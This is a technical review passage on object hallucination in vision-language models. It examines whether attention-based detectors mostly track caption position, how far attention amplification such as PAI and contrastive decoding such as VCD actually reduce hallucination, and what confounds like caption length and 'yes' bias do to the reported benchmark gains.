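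The table compares its AUROC with that of SVAR. Both detectors used only the first mention of each object.

| Model | Position only | SVAR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2% | 76.2% |

For both LLaVA models, counting tokens worked slightly better than measuring attention. SVAR scored higher here than the 74% Jiang and colleagues reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B, possibly because leaving out repeated mentions, which are mostly of real objects and get less attention, raises the average for real objects.

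Similar performance doesn't prove that SVAR depends on position, so Chen and colleagues changed the position directly. They took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the sentences before that point, and measured attention again. This changes both the position and the preceding content. In a second version, which changes mainly the content, they replaced those sentences with text that suited a caption but had nothing to do with the image.

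In LLaVA-1.5-13B, deletion raised SVAR, so the objects looked less like hallucinations. Chen and colleagues attribute about 93% of this change to position. The share was 98% for another attention-based detector, from *PAS* (2025), which sums a word's attention to the preceding caption text. *PAS* reports that this sum is higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones, but words later in a caption also have more preceding text to attend to.

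They then kept the original captions and replaced the pictures with a blank gray image. A detector that relied on visual evidence should have failed, because the gray image contains no objects. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR detected the hallucinated objects nearly as well as before, but a detector that uses the logit lens to search the image tokens for the object's name dropped to chance or below. For some of the other models, however, detectors responded to both position and the image.

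### When hallucinations come early

An object's position in the description can predict hallucination without causing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and that small objects are harder to recognize. For example, a model might wrongly report a handbag at the edge of a street scene because the object there is too small to recognize easily, and it might mention the handbag late for the same reason.

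To test how much detectors depend on this order, they asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious elements first. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions. Even among objects that appeared in both the original and new captions, SVAR's performance fell to nearly chance.

Attention to the image falls as the caption grows, and defenders of the neglect view could reply that this fall may be why late words are more often wrong. Position would then not be a rival cause, and a comparison at fixed positions would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

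The reply is reasonable, but words at the same position still differ in how much they attend to the image. If low attention caused errors, hallucinated words should tend to attend less than correct ones at the same position. *HaloProbe* found no such tendency on average. Goel, Das and Takahashi likewise found no robust difference between correct and incorrect points at the same stage of long chart outputs. The reordered captions also count against the reply, because the model hallucinated early in them, before much text had accumulated. Small objects are harder to recognize wherever they appear in a caption, which would explain both these early errors and the usual late ones.

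### Yes/no questions

Questions with one-word answers avoid the problem of position because the answer always comes at the same point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Verb Mirage*, used such questions to study hallucinated actions instead of objects. For example, they might show a picture of a person holding a cup and ask whether someone is washing a cup. They measured attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5's last layer, as a share of attention to image and text together.

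On questions where the right answer was "no", the model attended to the image more when it wrongly answered "yes" than when it answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions, attention to the image did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers.

The model may attend more to the image when it answers "yes", whether or not that answer is right. The pattern would then reverse on questions where the right answer is "yes", and wrong answers would get less attention because they are "no" answers. LLaVA-1.5 rarely says "no" when the right answer is "yes". On questions that named an object, it said "yes" to 97% of the actions that were present, but only 41% of its "yes" answers were right.

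The result covers only actions, in one layer of one model, so it can't settle the question for objects. It does show that an average over all questions could be misleading. If attention is higher for "yes" answers, the average difference in attention between right and wrong answers depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. *Verb Mirage* also reports that wrong answers came with less attention to the key areas of the image, though total attention to the image was not lower.

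### What attention still predicts

Attention contains information about hallucination beyond position. In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, SVAR beat the position-only detector by four to five points. Chen and colleagues gave SVAR some advantage by choosing the layers that detected hallucinations best in these models, but a score that only reflected position would be unlikely to gain that much. Wang and colleagues found that the older Qwen2-VL-7B paid equal attention to real and hallucinated objects, so the newest models may behave differently from LLaVA-1.5, or the results may again differ because of which layers were measured.

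The pattern of attention across heads is more informative than the total. *HaloProbe* trained a detector on the amount and spread of attention in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, together with the model's confidence and the word's position and repetitions. The detector's AUROC was 93.5%, but fell to 82.8% when random noise replaced the attention features.

A stricter test used data balanced so that hallucinated and real objects were equally common at each position, which meant position could not help tell them apart. The part of the detector that uses the model's internal signals still reached 87.7%, compared with about 92% on unbalanced data. The full detector did much worse on unusual cases, where hallucinated objects appeared near the start of a caption or real ones near the end. It was right 62.3% of the time on these, and a version trained without the correction for position was right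 52.7% of the time.

A pattern that survives these controls still may not cause hallucination. Suppose a blurry patch leads the model to write "handbag" and also makes several heads spread their attention over the image. The spread would then predict the error without causing it, and concentrating the attention would not make the patch clearer.

Object frequency could also affect the results. People appear in a large share of COCO photographs, so a model that writes "person" is usually right, and it may also attend to people more than to most other objects. Real objects would then get more attention on average even if attention had no effect on accuracy. Neither *HaloProbe* nor Chen and colleagues matched real and hallucinated objects by frequency, and no published study seems to have done so. A direct test would compare real and hallucinated mentions of the same object, such as a chair,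 at the same position in the caption.

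## Does amplifying attention to the image reduce hallucination?

If weak attention to the image causes object hallucination, raising that attention should make a model invent fewer objects. PAI, the best-known method of this kind, roughly halves the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contain a hallucinated object. But with PAI, the captions are about a fifth shorter and seem to leave out some real objects. When researchers raised the attention scores of all image tokens by the same amount, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more, so the total amount of attention can't be the only thing that matters.

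### How PAI works

Liu, Zheng and Chen designed PAI ("Pay Attention to Image") to counter text inertia. It needs no retraining and changes the choice of each new word in three steps:

1. In each attention head, it takes the current token's scores for the image tokens, before the softmax, and adds to each score $\alpha$ times its absolute value.
2. It does this only from the layer where an attention sink has formed on the first token. Liu, Zheng and Chen regard a sink as a sign that the head has attention to spare, and they find this layer by measuring the similarity of the model's internal vectors.
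3. It runs the model again without the image and subtracts part of that prediction from the normal one, which is a form of contrastive decoding.

The first and third steps are

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|, \qquad p = \gamma\, p_{\text{image}} - (\gamma - 1)\, p_{\text{text}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of image token $j$. Liu, Zheng and Chen set $\gamma$ to 1.1, so PAI takes 1.1 times the normal prediction and subtracts a tenth of the text-only one.

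Suppose a head attends to one text token with a score of 4 and two image tokens with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax gives the image 13% of the weight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the image scores become 3 and 0, and the image's share rises to 28%. The first image token's weight rises from 12% to 27%, while the second's falls slightly.

PAI therefore changes how a head spreads its attention over the image, as well as how much the image gets. When scores are positive, the patches that already had the most attention gain the most, as Liu, Zheng and Chen intend. When scores are negative, the patches that had the least attention gain the most. For example, scores of −1 and −3 become −0.5 and −1.5, which halves the gap between them.

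### How much PAI reduces hallucination

Liu, Zheng and Chen tested PAI on 500 COCO images, with responses of up to 512 tokens. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens. With greedy decoding, CHAIR_S fell from 46.6% to 24.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 51.2% to 37.6% for Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.3% for MiniGPT-4. With nucleus sampling, CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5 fell less, from 58.2% to 43.4%, perhaps because hallucinated words often remained among the candidates for sampling.

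The gains on POPE were small. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.8% on questions asked separately, and from 85.7% to 87.5% on questions asked in one long conversation. Liu, Zheng and Chen had expected little improvement on single questions, which have one-word answers.

Wang and colleagues reject the theory behind PAI, yet they also found that PAI produced large reductions in CHAIR_S (from 49.8% to 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.4% to 24.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B). PAI could work even if its theory is wrong, since extra attention could help a model that misreads a blurry patch for reasons other than inattention.

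In *See Only When Needed*, Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the result that differs most from PAI's own. They ran PAI on LLaVA-1.5 with captions of up to 128 tokens, and CHAIR_S fell only from 56.6% to 54.0%. Jiang and colleagues had found a drop from 52.4% to 24.2% with the same token limit.

Different decoding may explain part of this gap. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 averaged 80.8% on POPE's COCO questions. Liu, Zheng and Chen got a similar 80.3% with nucleus sampling, but 84.8% with greedy decoding. The strength of the amplification could also matter, because Lei and colleagues used each rival method's default settings, and PAI's effect depends heavily on $\alpha$.

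The groups also disagree about which step of PAI is mainly responsible for reducing hallucination. Lei and colleagues credit contrastive decoding with most of PAI's gains. But Jiang and colleagues applied only the attention step, in layers 5–18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and got a CHAIR_S of 26.6%. Liu, Zheng and Chen found that raising the contrastive decoding weight $\gamma$ from 1.1 to 2.0 left LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S between 23% and 25%. For this model's captions, at least, the reduction seems to come from the attention step.

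### The cost in real objects

PAI has almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5 at low strength, and it damages the captions at high strength. The table shows what happened as Liu, Zheng and Chen raised $\alpha$. The object F1 combines precision (the share of mentioned objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the caption mentions). They do not list recall separately, but one can estimate it by taking precision $P$ as 1 minus CHAIR_I:

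$$R = \frac{F_1\, P}{2P - F_1}$$

| $\alpha$ | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object F1 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 76.9 | 69 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 | 47 |

Between 0.5 and 0.6, CHAIR_S dropped to 7.8%, but the captions also omitted about a quarter of the real objects they had named before. At 0.7, the output deteriorated so much that Liu, Zheng and Chen stopped the experiment.

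Even the recommended setting of 0.5 lowers recall by about 6 points. Precision rises by 7 points, so F1 barely changes. Another table in the paper gives an F1 of 75.7 for the same setting, which would put recall at 64%. These estimates are rough, because CHAIR_I and F1 may treat repeated mentions differently.

The results for Shikra are more favorable. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, its CHAIR_S fell from 56.2% to 37.2% while its F1 rose from 74.6 to 76.7. Recall, calculated with the same formula, is 67% both before and after, so Shikra seems to have made fewer errors without missing more real objects. The useful range of $\alpha$ is narrow here too, since CHAIR_S was still 51.6% at 0.5 and F1 fell to 64.9 at 0.7.

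The AMBER benchmark directly measures coverage, the share of annotated objects that a model's descriptions mention, and Wang and colleagues found almost no loss with PAI. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions with any hallucination fell from 32.0% to 18.4%, while coverage went from 51.0% to 50.7%. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinated descriptions fell from 31.7% to 26.2%, and coverage barely changed. This is the strongest evidence that PAI does more than make a model cautious, although these results include the effect of PAI's contrastive step.

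LLaVA-1.5's captions did not lose detail in GPT-4V's scoring either. In PAI's own evaluation on COCO images, the method raised their average accuracy score from 5.62 to 6.46 out of 10 and their detail score from 5.24 to 5.36. But Shikra's detail score fell from 5.25 to 5.05.

### Shorter captions

CHAIR favors short captions, so a fair comparison needs captions of similar length. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports average caption length next to CHAIR_S in a table that includes the paper's own method, Owl.

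| Model | Greedy decoding: CHAIR_S, length | PAI: CHAIR_S, length | Owl: CHAIR_S, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4, 108.7 | 31.8, 85.2 | 26.2, 98.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.2, 79.5 | 24.8, 65.9 | 21.2, 73.6 |
| Shikra | 51.9, 118.9 | 37.6, 94.7 | 29.3, 108.2 |

PAI shortens the captions by 17% to 22%. Yu and colleagues found that increasing attention to the image reduced hallucination and shortened the output, while increasing attention to the text had the opposite effects. This pattern would appear if attention affected hallucination directly, but also if it affected only length, since longer captions contain more hallucinations.

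Owl is designed to balance attention to the image and the text. It makes two predictions, one with image attention scores raised and text scores lowered, and one with the reverse. It then uses contrastive decoding to favor words that are more likely in the first prediction than in the second. In each layer, Owl adjusts the strength of the score changes when the ratio of average attention per image token to average attention per text token is low. The paper describes making the changes stronger in this case, but its printed formula makes them weaker.

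Owl's captions are longer than PAI's and contain fewer hallucinations in all three models, so shorter captions can't explain the whole improvement. However, Yu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs for every method, which makes small differences unreliable. Contrastive decoding may also explain part of Owl's advantage.

For another comparison, Jiang and colleagues captioned the same images with LLaVA-1.5-7B under several fixed length limits. The last row shows their amplification method, which favors patches that many attention heads score highly.

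| Method | CHAIR_S, 64 tokens | F1, 64 tokens | CHAIR_S, 512 tokens | F1, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 23.8 | 74.7 | 53.0 | 76.7 |
| Beam search | 17.6 | 75.1 | 55.6 | 77.5 |
| PAI | 19.8 | 74.0 | 24.2 | 75.2 |
| Head agreement | 18.2 | 73.9 | 25.0 | 76.1 |

Stopping the unmodified model's captions after 64 tokens gives about the same CHAIR_S as PAI with full captions, and the F1 is only half a point lower. With beam search, the shortened captions have a clearly lower CHAIR_S than PAI's full captions and nearly the same F1. Good scores on these two metrics therefore don't require changing the model's attention.

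When every method stops at 64 tokens, amplification still helps, but much less. CHAIR_S falls by 4.0 points with PAI (20 of 500 captions) and by 5.6 points with head agreement (28 of 500), compared with 28 or 29 points for full captions. Beam search does slightly better than both. The limit puts amplification at some disadvantage because it removes the later part of the caption, where most hallucinations occur and where extra attention to the image should help most.

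The later part of PAI's captions contains few new errors. Raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens adds 29 points to CHAIR_S with greedy decoding but only 4 with PAI. The model may be describing the rest of the picture correctly, or it may be adding little. In one example from Liu, Zheng and Chen, the original caption of a garden bench mentions two people, and PAI's caption leaves them out. But PAI's caption also says twice that the bench is in the middle of the scene with trees and bushes behind it. Captions of equal length can therefore name different numbers of objects, so a comparison needs to match recall as well as length.

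### Choosing the layers and heads

Later methods amplify attention only in certain layers, heads or steps. *ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) introduces Visual Amplification Fusion (VAF), which amplifies attention to the image in the middle layers. To choose these layers, Yin and colleagues multiplied each attention weight in LLaVA-1.5-7B by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would affect the answer. On 500 POPE questions, attention from the instruction to the image mattered most in layers 8–15.

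In each of these layers, VAF selects the half of the heads that attend most to the image. In those heads, it raises the instruction tokens' attention scores for the image and lowers their scores for the system prompt. PAI instead changes the attention of the token that produces the next word. VAF therefore fits more closely with the finding that question tokens collect visual information in the first half of the network and pass it on.

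The two methods also treat negative scores differently. PAI adds a multiple of the score's absolute value, while VAF adds a multiple of the score itself. With a factor of 0.5, an image score of −2 becomes −1 under PAI but −3 under VAF, so VAF amplifies the image only where the scores are positive. Yin and colleagues report that VAF improves results by about 3% on POPE and 7% on MME, with no loss of caption quality on Nocaps and almost no loss of speed.

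The head-agreement method of Jiang and colleagues averages the absolute scores that all heads in a layer give to a patch, then adds $\alpha$ times this average to the patch's score in every head. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a layer has four heads. If all four give a patch a score of 4, each score rises by 2, but if one gives it 4 and the others give it 0, each score rises by only 0.5. The method therefore favors patches on which the heads agree. But because it uses absolute values, a patch that all four heads score at −4 also has each score raised by 2.

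Head agreement halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S without contrastive decoding. It also did better than PAI's attention step in the same layers, slightly on LLaVA-1.5-7B (25.0% versus 26.6%) and by a wide margin on Shikra (23.8% versus 45.8%). Part of this advantage may come from amplifying attention to the image more strongly, since Shikra's F1 fell from 75.3 with greedy decoding to 72.7. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5-13B and found a smaller gain than Jiang and colleagues had. On AMBER, the share of this model's descriptions with a hallucination fell only from 31.7% to 30.6%.

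Jiang and colleagues also moved the same amplification to other layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Layers | CHAIR_S | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 53.0 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 77.2 |

Amplifying attention to the image in layers 19–31 had no benefit, which counts against the popular explanation that hallucination comes from weak attention to the image in those layers. Amplifying it in the first five layers achieved nearly four fifths of the reduction and left F1 slightly higher than with no intervention, so the benefit isn't specific to the middle layers either.

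The sinks that Kang and colleagues found among the image tokens complicate all of these methods. If a sink has a large positive score, PAI raises it more than it raises the scores of useful patches. Methods that move attention away from these sinks could increase the useful visual information without increasing the image's total share of attention. Wang and colleagues count Kang and colleagues among those who propose reallocating or amplifying attention.

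### Intervening only at uncertain steps

Lei and colleagues argue that a model needs extra attention to the image only when it is uncertain. At each deep layer, their method, Context-aware Attention Intervention (CAI), uses the logit lens to predict the next word from the previous layer's vector. It intervenes at that layer only if the entropy of this prediction is above a threshold. In one test, the best threshold was 0.1. For a choice between two words, this corresponds to probabilities of about 98% and 2%, so even slight doubt triggers the intervention.

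CAI is also meant to favor relevant patches. It compares the current token's vector in layer 0 with each image token, passes the similarity through a sigmoid, and uses the result in place of PAI's $\alpha$. As Lei and colleagues define it, the similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid gives values between 0.27 and 0.73. An unrelated patch gets 0.5, the same as PAI's setting for LLaVA-1.5. CAI therefore favors relevant patches only mildly, and it differs from PAI mainly in its choice of layers and steps.

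With output capped at 128 tokens, CAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 56.6% to 39.6%, or to 43.6% without its optional contrastive step. The improvement on InstructBLIP was small (54.2% to 52.8%). Lei and colleagues tuned CAI's settings by grid search but ran the rival methods with their defaults, which favors CAI. They also note that CAI misses confident errors. In one example, the model wrote "plane" with so little uncertainty that CAI never intervened.

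Jiang and colleagues found no benefit in layers 27–31, which is hard to reconcile with a gain from the deep layers. Lei and colleagues obtained their best POPE result when CAI started at layer 27, but they compared only starting layers from 25 to 30, so this doesn't show that late layers are better than middle ones. The two methods also increase scores differently. Head agreement gives a patch the same increase in every head, while CAI raises each head's scores in proportion to their size. The two groups probably used different decoding too, and making a hallucinated word slightly less likely can help with sampling even if the top word never changes. Testing both methods in the same layers with the same decoding could show which difference matters.

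### Changing what the first token carries

Attention can also shift towards the image without being amplified directly. The largest attention sink usually forms at the first token of the sequence, which can normally attend only to itself and so carries no information about the image or the question. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let this token attend to the entire prompt in one chosen layer during prompt processing. Later tokens can then get a summary of the image and the question from it.

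The first token became specific to its input. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhu and colleagues could use its vector to identify which of 500 prompts it came from up to 97% of the time. Later layers then attended less to the first token. In the Gemma 3 models, most of the freed attention went to the image, but in Qwen3-VL-8B nearly all of it went to the question and instructions.

These shifts in attention do not match the changes in accuracy on POPE. Zhu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, with and without the change to the first token. With the change, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose attention to the image hardly increased. For Gemma 3, it rose from 82.2% to 82.8% in the 4B version and fell from 85.1% to 84.7% in the 12B version. Qwen3-VL-8B also scored 89.2% when it answered directly, so the change mainly recovered the accuracy it had lost by reasoning step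 by step. The differences are small, and some are within the variation between runs.

The method was more consistent on multi-step reasoning tasks. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 65.9% to 68.1% on M3CoT, a multiple-choice test of such reasoning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the size of the attention shift does not by itself explain the gains, because the information in the first token also changes.

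### Testing whether attention is responsible

An amplification method changes several things at once, including the image's total share of attention, the distribution of that attention over patches, and the length of the caption. A lower CHAIR score supports the neglect view only if the larger share caused it. The most direct test is to add the same amount to every image patch's attention score before the softmax, which increases the image's share and keeps the relative weights of the patches the same.

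Liu, Zheng and Chen ran this test as a comparison for PAI. They added 1.0 to the score of every image token, following an earlier method called Prompt Highlighter. CHAIR_S rose from 46.2% to 52.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.0% to 46.6% for the 13B version. In the example with scores of 4, 2 and 0, adding 1.0 to both image scores would raise the image's share from 13% to 29%, slightly more than PAI does. So a similar increase in total attention can come with either more or less hallucination, depending on how the attention is spread.

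This result counts against the simplest version of the neglect view, but it comes from only one intervention at one strength. PAI slightly increased CHAIR_S at an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and reduced it only from about 0.5, so a larger constant might also reduce hallucination. The increases in real heads may also have differed in size from PAI's.

A stricter control would assign the increases that PAI computes for each head to random patches. If CHAIR_S fell just as far at the same recall, the benefit would come from disturbing the model, perhaps because a disturbed model describes less. If it fell only with the original assignment, the added visual information would be the more likely cause. The layer test by Jiang and colleagues is a partial control, since the same rule had no benefit in layers 19–31. But a change in an early layer passes through more of the network, so the disturbance may not have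 been equal.

Answers on POPE have a fixed length, but gains there still need to be checked for a general shift towards "no". Lei and colleagues report that CAI combined with contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions from 75.9% to 82.8%, and its F1 from 78.3 to 82.7. Half of the questions are about present objects, so the rate of "yes" answers can be calculated from these figures. It fell from 35% to 17% for absent objects and from 87% to 83% for present ones. The model became better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, but it also said "yes" less often overall. Its F1 of 82.7 is still below the 84.2 that Liu, Li and colleagues reported for the unmodified model.

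Improvements on standard tests may also not carry over to ordinary use. Li, Wang and colleagues tested four methods for reducing hallucination in multi-turn conversations, where questions build on earlier answers and sometimes wrongly assume that an object is in the image. Only RLAIF-V, which retrains the model with feedback from other AI models, consistently reduced hallucination. The other three, including OPERA, did no better than the original models or did worse. None of the four amplifies attention to the image, so the result is a reason to test PAI and its successors in conversation, but not direct evidence against them.

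## Does contrastive decoding work by removing the language prior?

Contrastive decoding runs a vision-language model twice for every word, once normally and once with a degraded image or prompt, and subtracts part of the degraded run's scores from the normal run's. The degraded run is supposed to reflect the language prior, so the subtraction should lower the scores of words that are likely only because of that prior.

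The best-known version, Visual Contrastive Decoding, does not seem to work by removing the language prior. Its gains on POPE come mostly from making the model answer "yes" more often and from an added rule that discards unlikely words. Some other versions favor real objects over absent ones in a multiple-choice test, but that test did not include greedy decoding.

### The subtraction and the plausibility constraint

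If $z(w)$ is the normal score of a word $w$ and $z'(w)$ is its score in the degraded run, contrastive decoding chooses the next word from

$$(1+\alpha)\,z(w) - \alpha\,z'(w) = z(w) + \alpha\,[z(w) - z'(w)].$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1, which raises a word's score by exactly as much as the degradation lowers it. A real object can therefore overtake a hallucinated one only if the degradation lowers the real object's score more.

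Suppose a model has written "a kitchen with a" about a picture that contains an oven but no microwave. The table shows three invented cases with $\alpha = 1$.

| Case | Word | Normal score | Degraded score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text favors "microwave" | oven | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| | microwave | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| The degradation lowers both scores equally | oven | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
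| | microwave | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| The model mistakes a bread bin for a microwave | oven | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| | microwave | 4.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

In the first case, the subtraction reverses the ranking and the model writes "oven". In the second, no value of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking. In the third, the degradation hides the bread bin that caused the error, so "microwave" loses the most in the degraded run and gains the most from the subtraction. A larger $\alpha$ makes this error worse.

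Even in the first case, contrastive decoding does not remove the prior. Suppose the text adds 2 to the score of "oven" and 4 to the score of "microwave", while the image adds 2 and 0.5. If the degraded run contains only the text's contribution, the contrastive scores are 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 and 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. The method doubles the image's contribution and leaves the text's unchanged. At best, then, it makes the visual evidence outweigh the prior, and it also amplifies any visual evidence that is misleading.

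The subtraction can also promote an absurd word that happens to score very low in the degraded run. Most methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which keeps only words whose normal probability $p$ satisfies

$$p(w) \ge \beta \max_{u} p(u).$$

With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint keeps only words at least a tenth as probable as the top word, so a word's score can be at most 2.3 below the top word's. If "oven" scored 2.0 and "microwave" 4.5, the constraint would discard "oven" regardless of how the subtraction changed its score.

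### Four ways to degrade the input

The main methods differ in how they produce the degraded run:

- Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), from 2023, adds random noise to the picture. With the details gone, the model is supposed to fall back on its prior.
- Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) leaves the picture intact and adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused objects detector".
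- Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention in an early layer. For LLaVA-1.5, a typical setting keeps 100 of the 576 tokens after layer 2.
- Attentional Vision Calibration (AvisC) keeps the image tokens that receive unusually high attention and sets the others to zero. Its designers call these "blind" tokens, on the theory that they carry little useful information.

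SID and AvisC thus keep image tokens from opposite ends of the attention ranking. AvisC's choice makes sense if many highly attended tokens are sinks. Kang and colleagues found such sinks among LLaVA-1.5's image tokens. NoLan and PAI go further than all four methods by removing the image entirely from the run whose scores they subtract.

Many papers on contrastive decoding reported gains on POPE over a sampling baseline. Yin, Si and Wang repeated such comparisons for VCD, ICD and SID in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025). The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's percentage accuracy on POPE's COCO questions. All rows except the last use sampling.

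| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 |
| VCD | 87.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
| ICD | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| SID | 86.6 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |

All three methods beat ordinary sampling on every split. But the constraint without any subtraction does exactly as well as ICD and better than VCD and SID on the adversarial split. Greedy decoding matches or beats every method except VCD on the random split.

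Yin and colleagues explain the constraint's effect with a question about a cell phone that is not in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. The constraint discards any token with less than a tenth of the top probability, in this case 9.12%, so it removes "yes". The model then always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding, even though it uses the image the same way as before.

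### The shift towards "yes"

Greedy decoding removes this advantage, because the constraint never discards the top word. VCD can still raise accuracy on POPE, but Yin and colleagues found that it does so by making the model answer "yes" more often. Without VCD, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" to only 39.2% of the random COCO questions, although "yes" is correct for 50% of them. With VCD, the share rises to 46.4%, and accuracy also rises.

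Half of the questions ask about absent objects, so the rate at which the model wrongly answers "yes" to those questions is 0.5 plus its overall share of "yes" answers minus its accuracy. The table gives this rate, calculated from the published figures.

| Split | Greedy: accuracy | Greedy: absent objects affirmed | VCD: accuracy | VCD: absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 2.1% | 88.6% | 7.8% |
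| Popular | 85.8% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 12.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | 9.0% | 81.9% | 21.2% |

VCD, a method for reducing object hallucination, more than doubles the rate of hallucinated "yes" answers on every split of the hallucination test. Accuracy still rises on two splits because the model also correctly answers "yes" for 85% of the objects that are present, up from 76%.

The shift happens because the model often misses objects when noise hides part of a picture, and so answers "no". Subtracting the noisy run, which leans towards "no", pushes the final answer towards "yes". The noisy run doesn't bring out hallucinations, although VCD's design assumes it does. By the same formula, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for about 1.5% of absent objects in noisy pictures from the random split, slightly fewer than in clean ones.

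Yin and colleagues then tested two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other switches the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random COCO questions, the added instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD. The switching rule raised the 7B version's accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD.

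If the gains come from correcting a bias towards "no", they should disappear where no such bias exists. On the adversarial questions from GQA, a different image collection, LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

### Whether the correction depends on the error

A shift in the overall rate of "yes" answers could hide a useful correction of individual errors. Bendre and colleagues looked for such a correction in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions from POPE. For each "yes" answer, they measured how much the subtraction changed the score of "yes" relative to "no". A useful correction would lower this relative score more for hallucinated answers than for correct ones.

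They measure this as the chance that the method pushes a random hallucinated answer further from "yes" than a random correct one, where 50% means no relation. The chance was 52.3% for VCD, and the 95% confidence interval included 50%. It was 63.9% for ICD and 69.1% for SID. The next table shows the average shifts, in logits.

| Method | Hallucinated "yes" answers | Correct "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
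| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". SID separates hallucinated answers from correct ones better, but it also strengthens most hallucinated answers, though less than it strengthens correct ones. ICD moves hallucinated answers towards "no", but the shift is tiny compared with the median lead of "yes" over "no", which is 3.16.

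The measurement could detect a useful correction. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors whether an object was present, and a correction built from its predictions scored about 88% on the same measure. The information was already available by layer 8 of 32, so LLaVA-1.5-7B contains what a selective correction would need. Much of this information also survives in the degraded runs, so the subtraction can cancel part of the visual evidence as well as the prior.

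A second control replaced the subtraction with a constant added to the score of "yes" on every question. A constant of 0.84 gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. This constant was chosen on the same questions used to measure accuracy, which gives it a slight advantage. But a constant equal to VCD's average shift needs no such tuning and reached 86.48%, so the variation in VCD's shift from question to question lowered accuracy.

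The best constant is positive, so it also makes the model affirm more absent objects. It raises accuracy because LLaVA-1.5-7B missed 1,047 objects that were present in this test and affirmed 257 that were not. POPE accuracy weights both errors equally, so most of the possible improvement would come from correcting missed objects, not hallucinations.

### Sampling, greedy decoding and noise in captions

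Captioning tests avoid a model's bias toward answering "yes" or "no". Bendre and colleagues captioned 500 COCO images with three models, using sampling for every method except greedy decoding. The table shows CHAIR_S in percent. The VCD and SID results include the plausibility constraint.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
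| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
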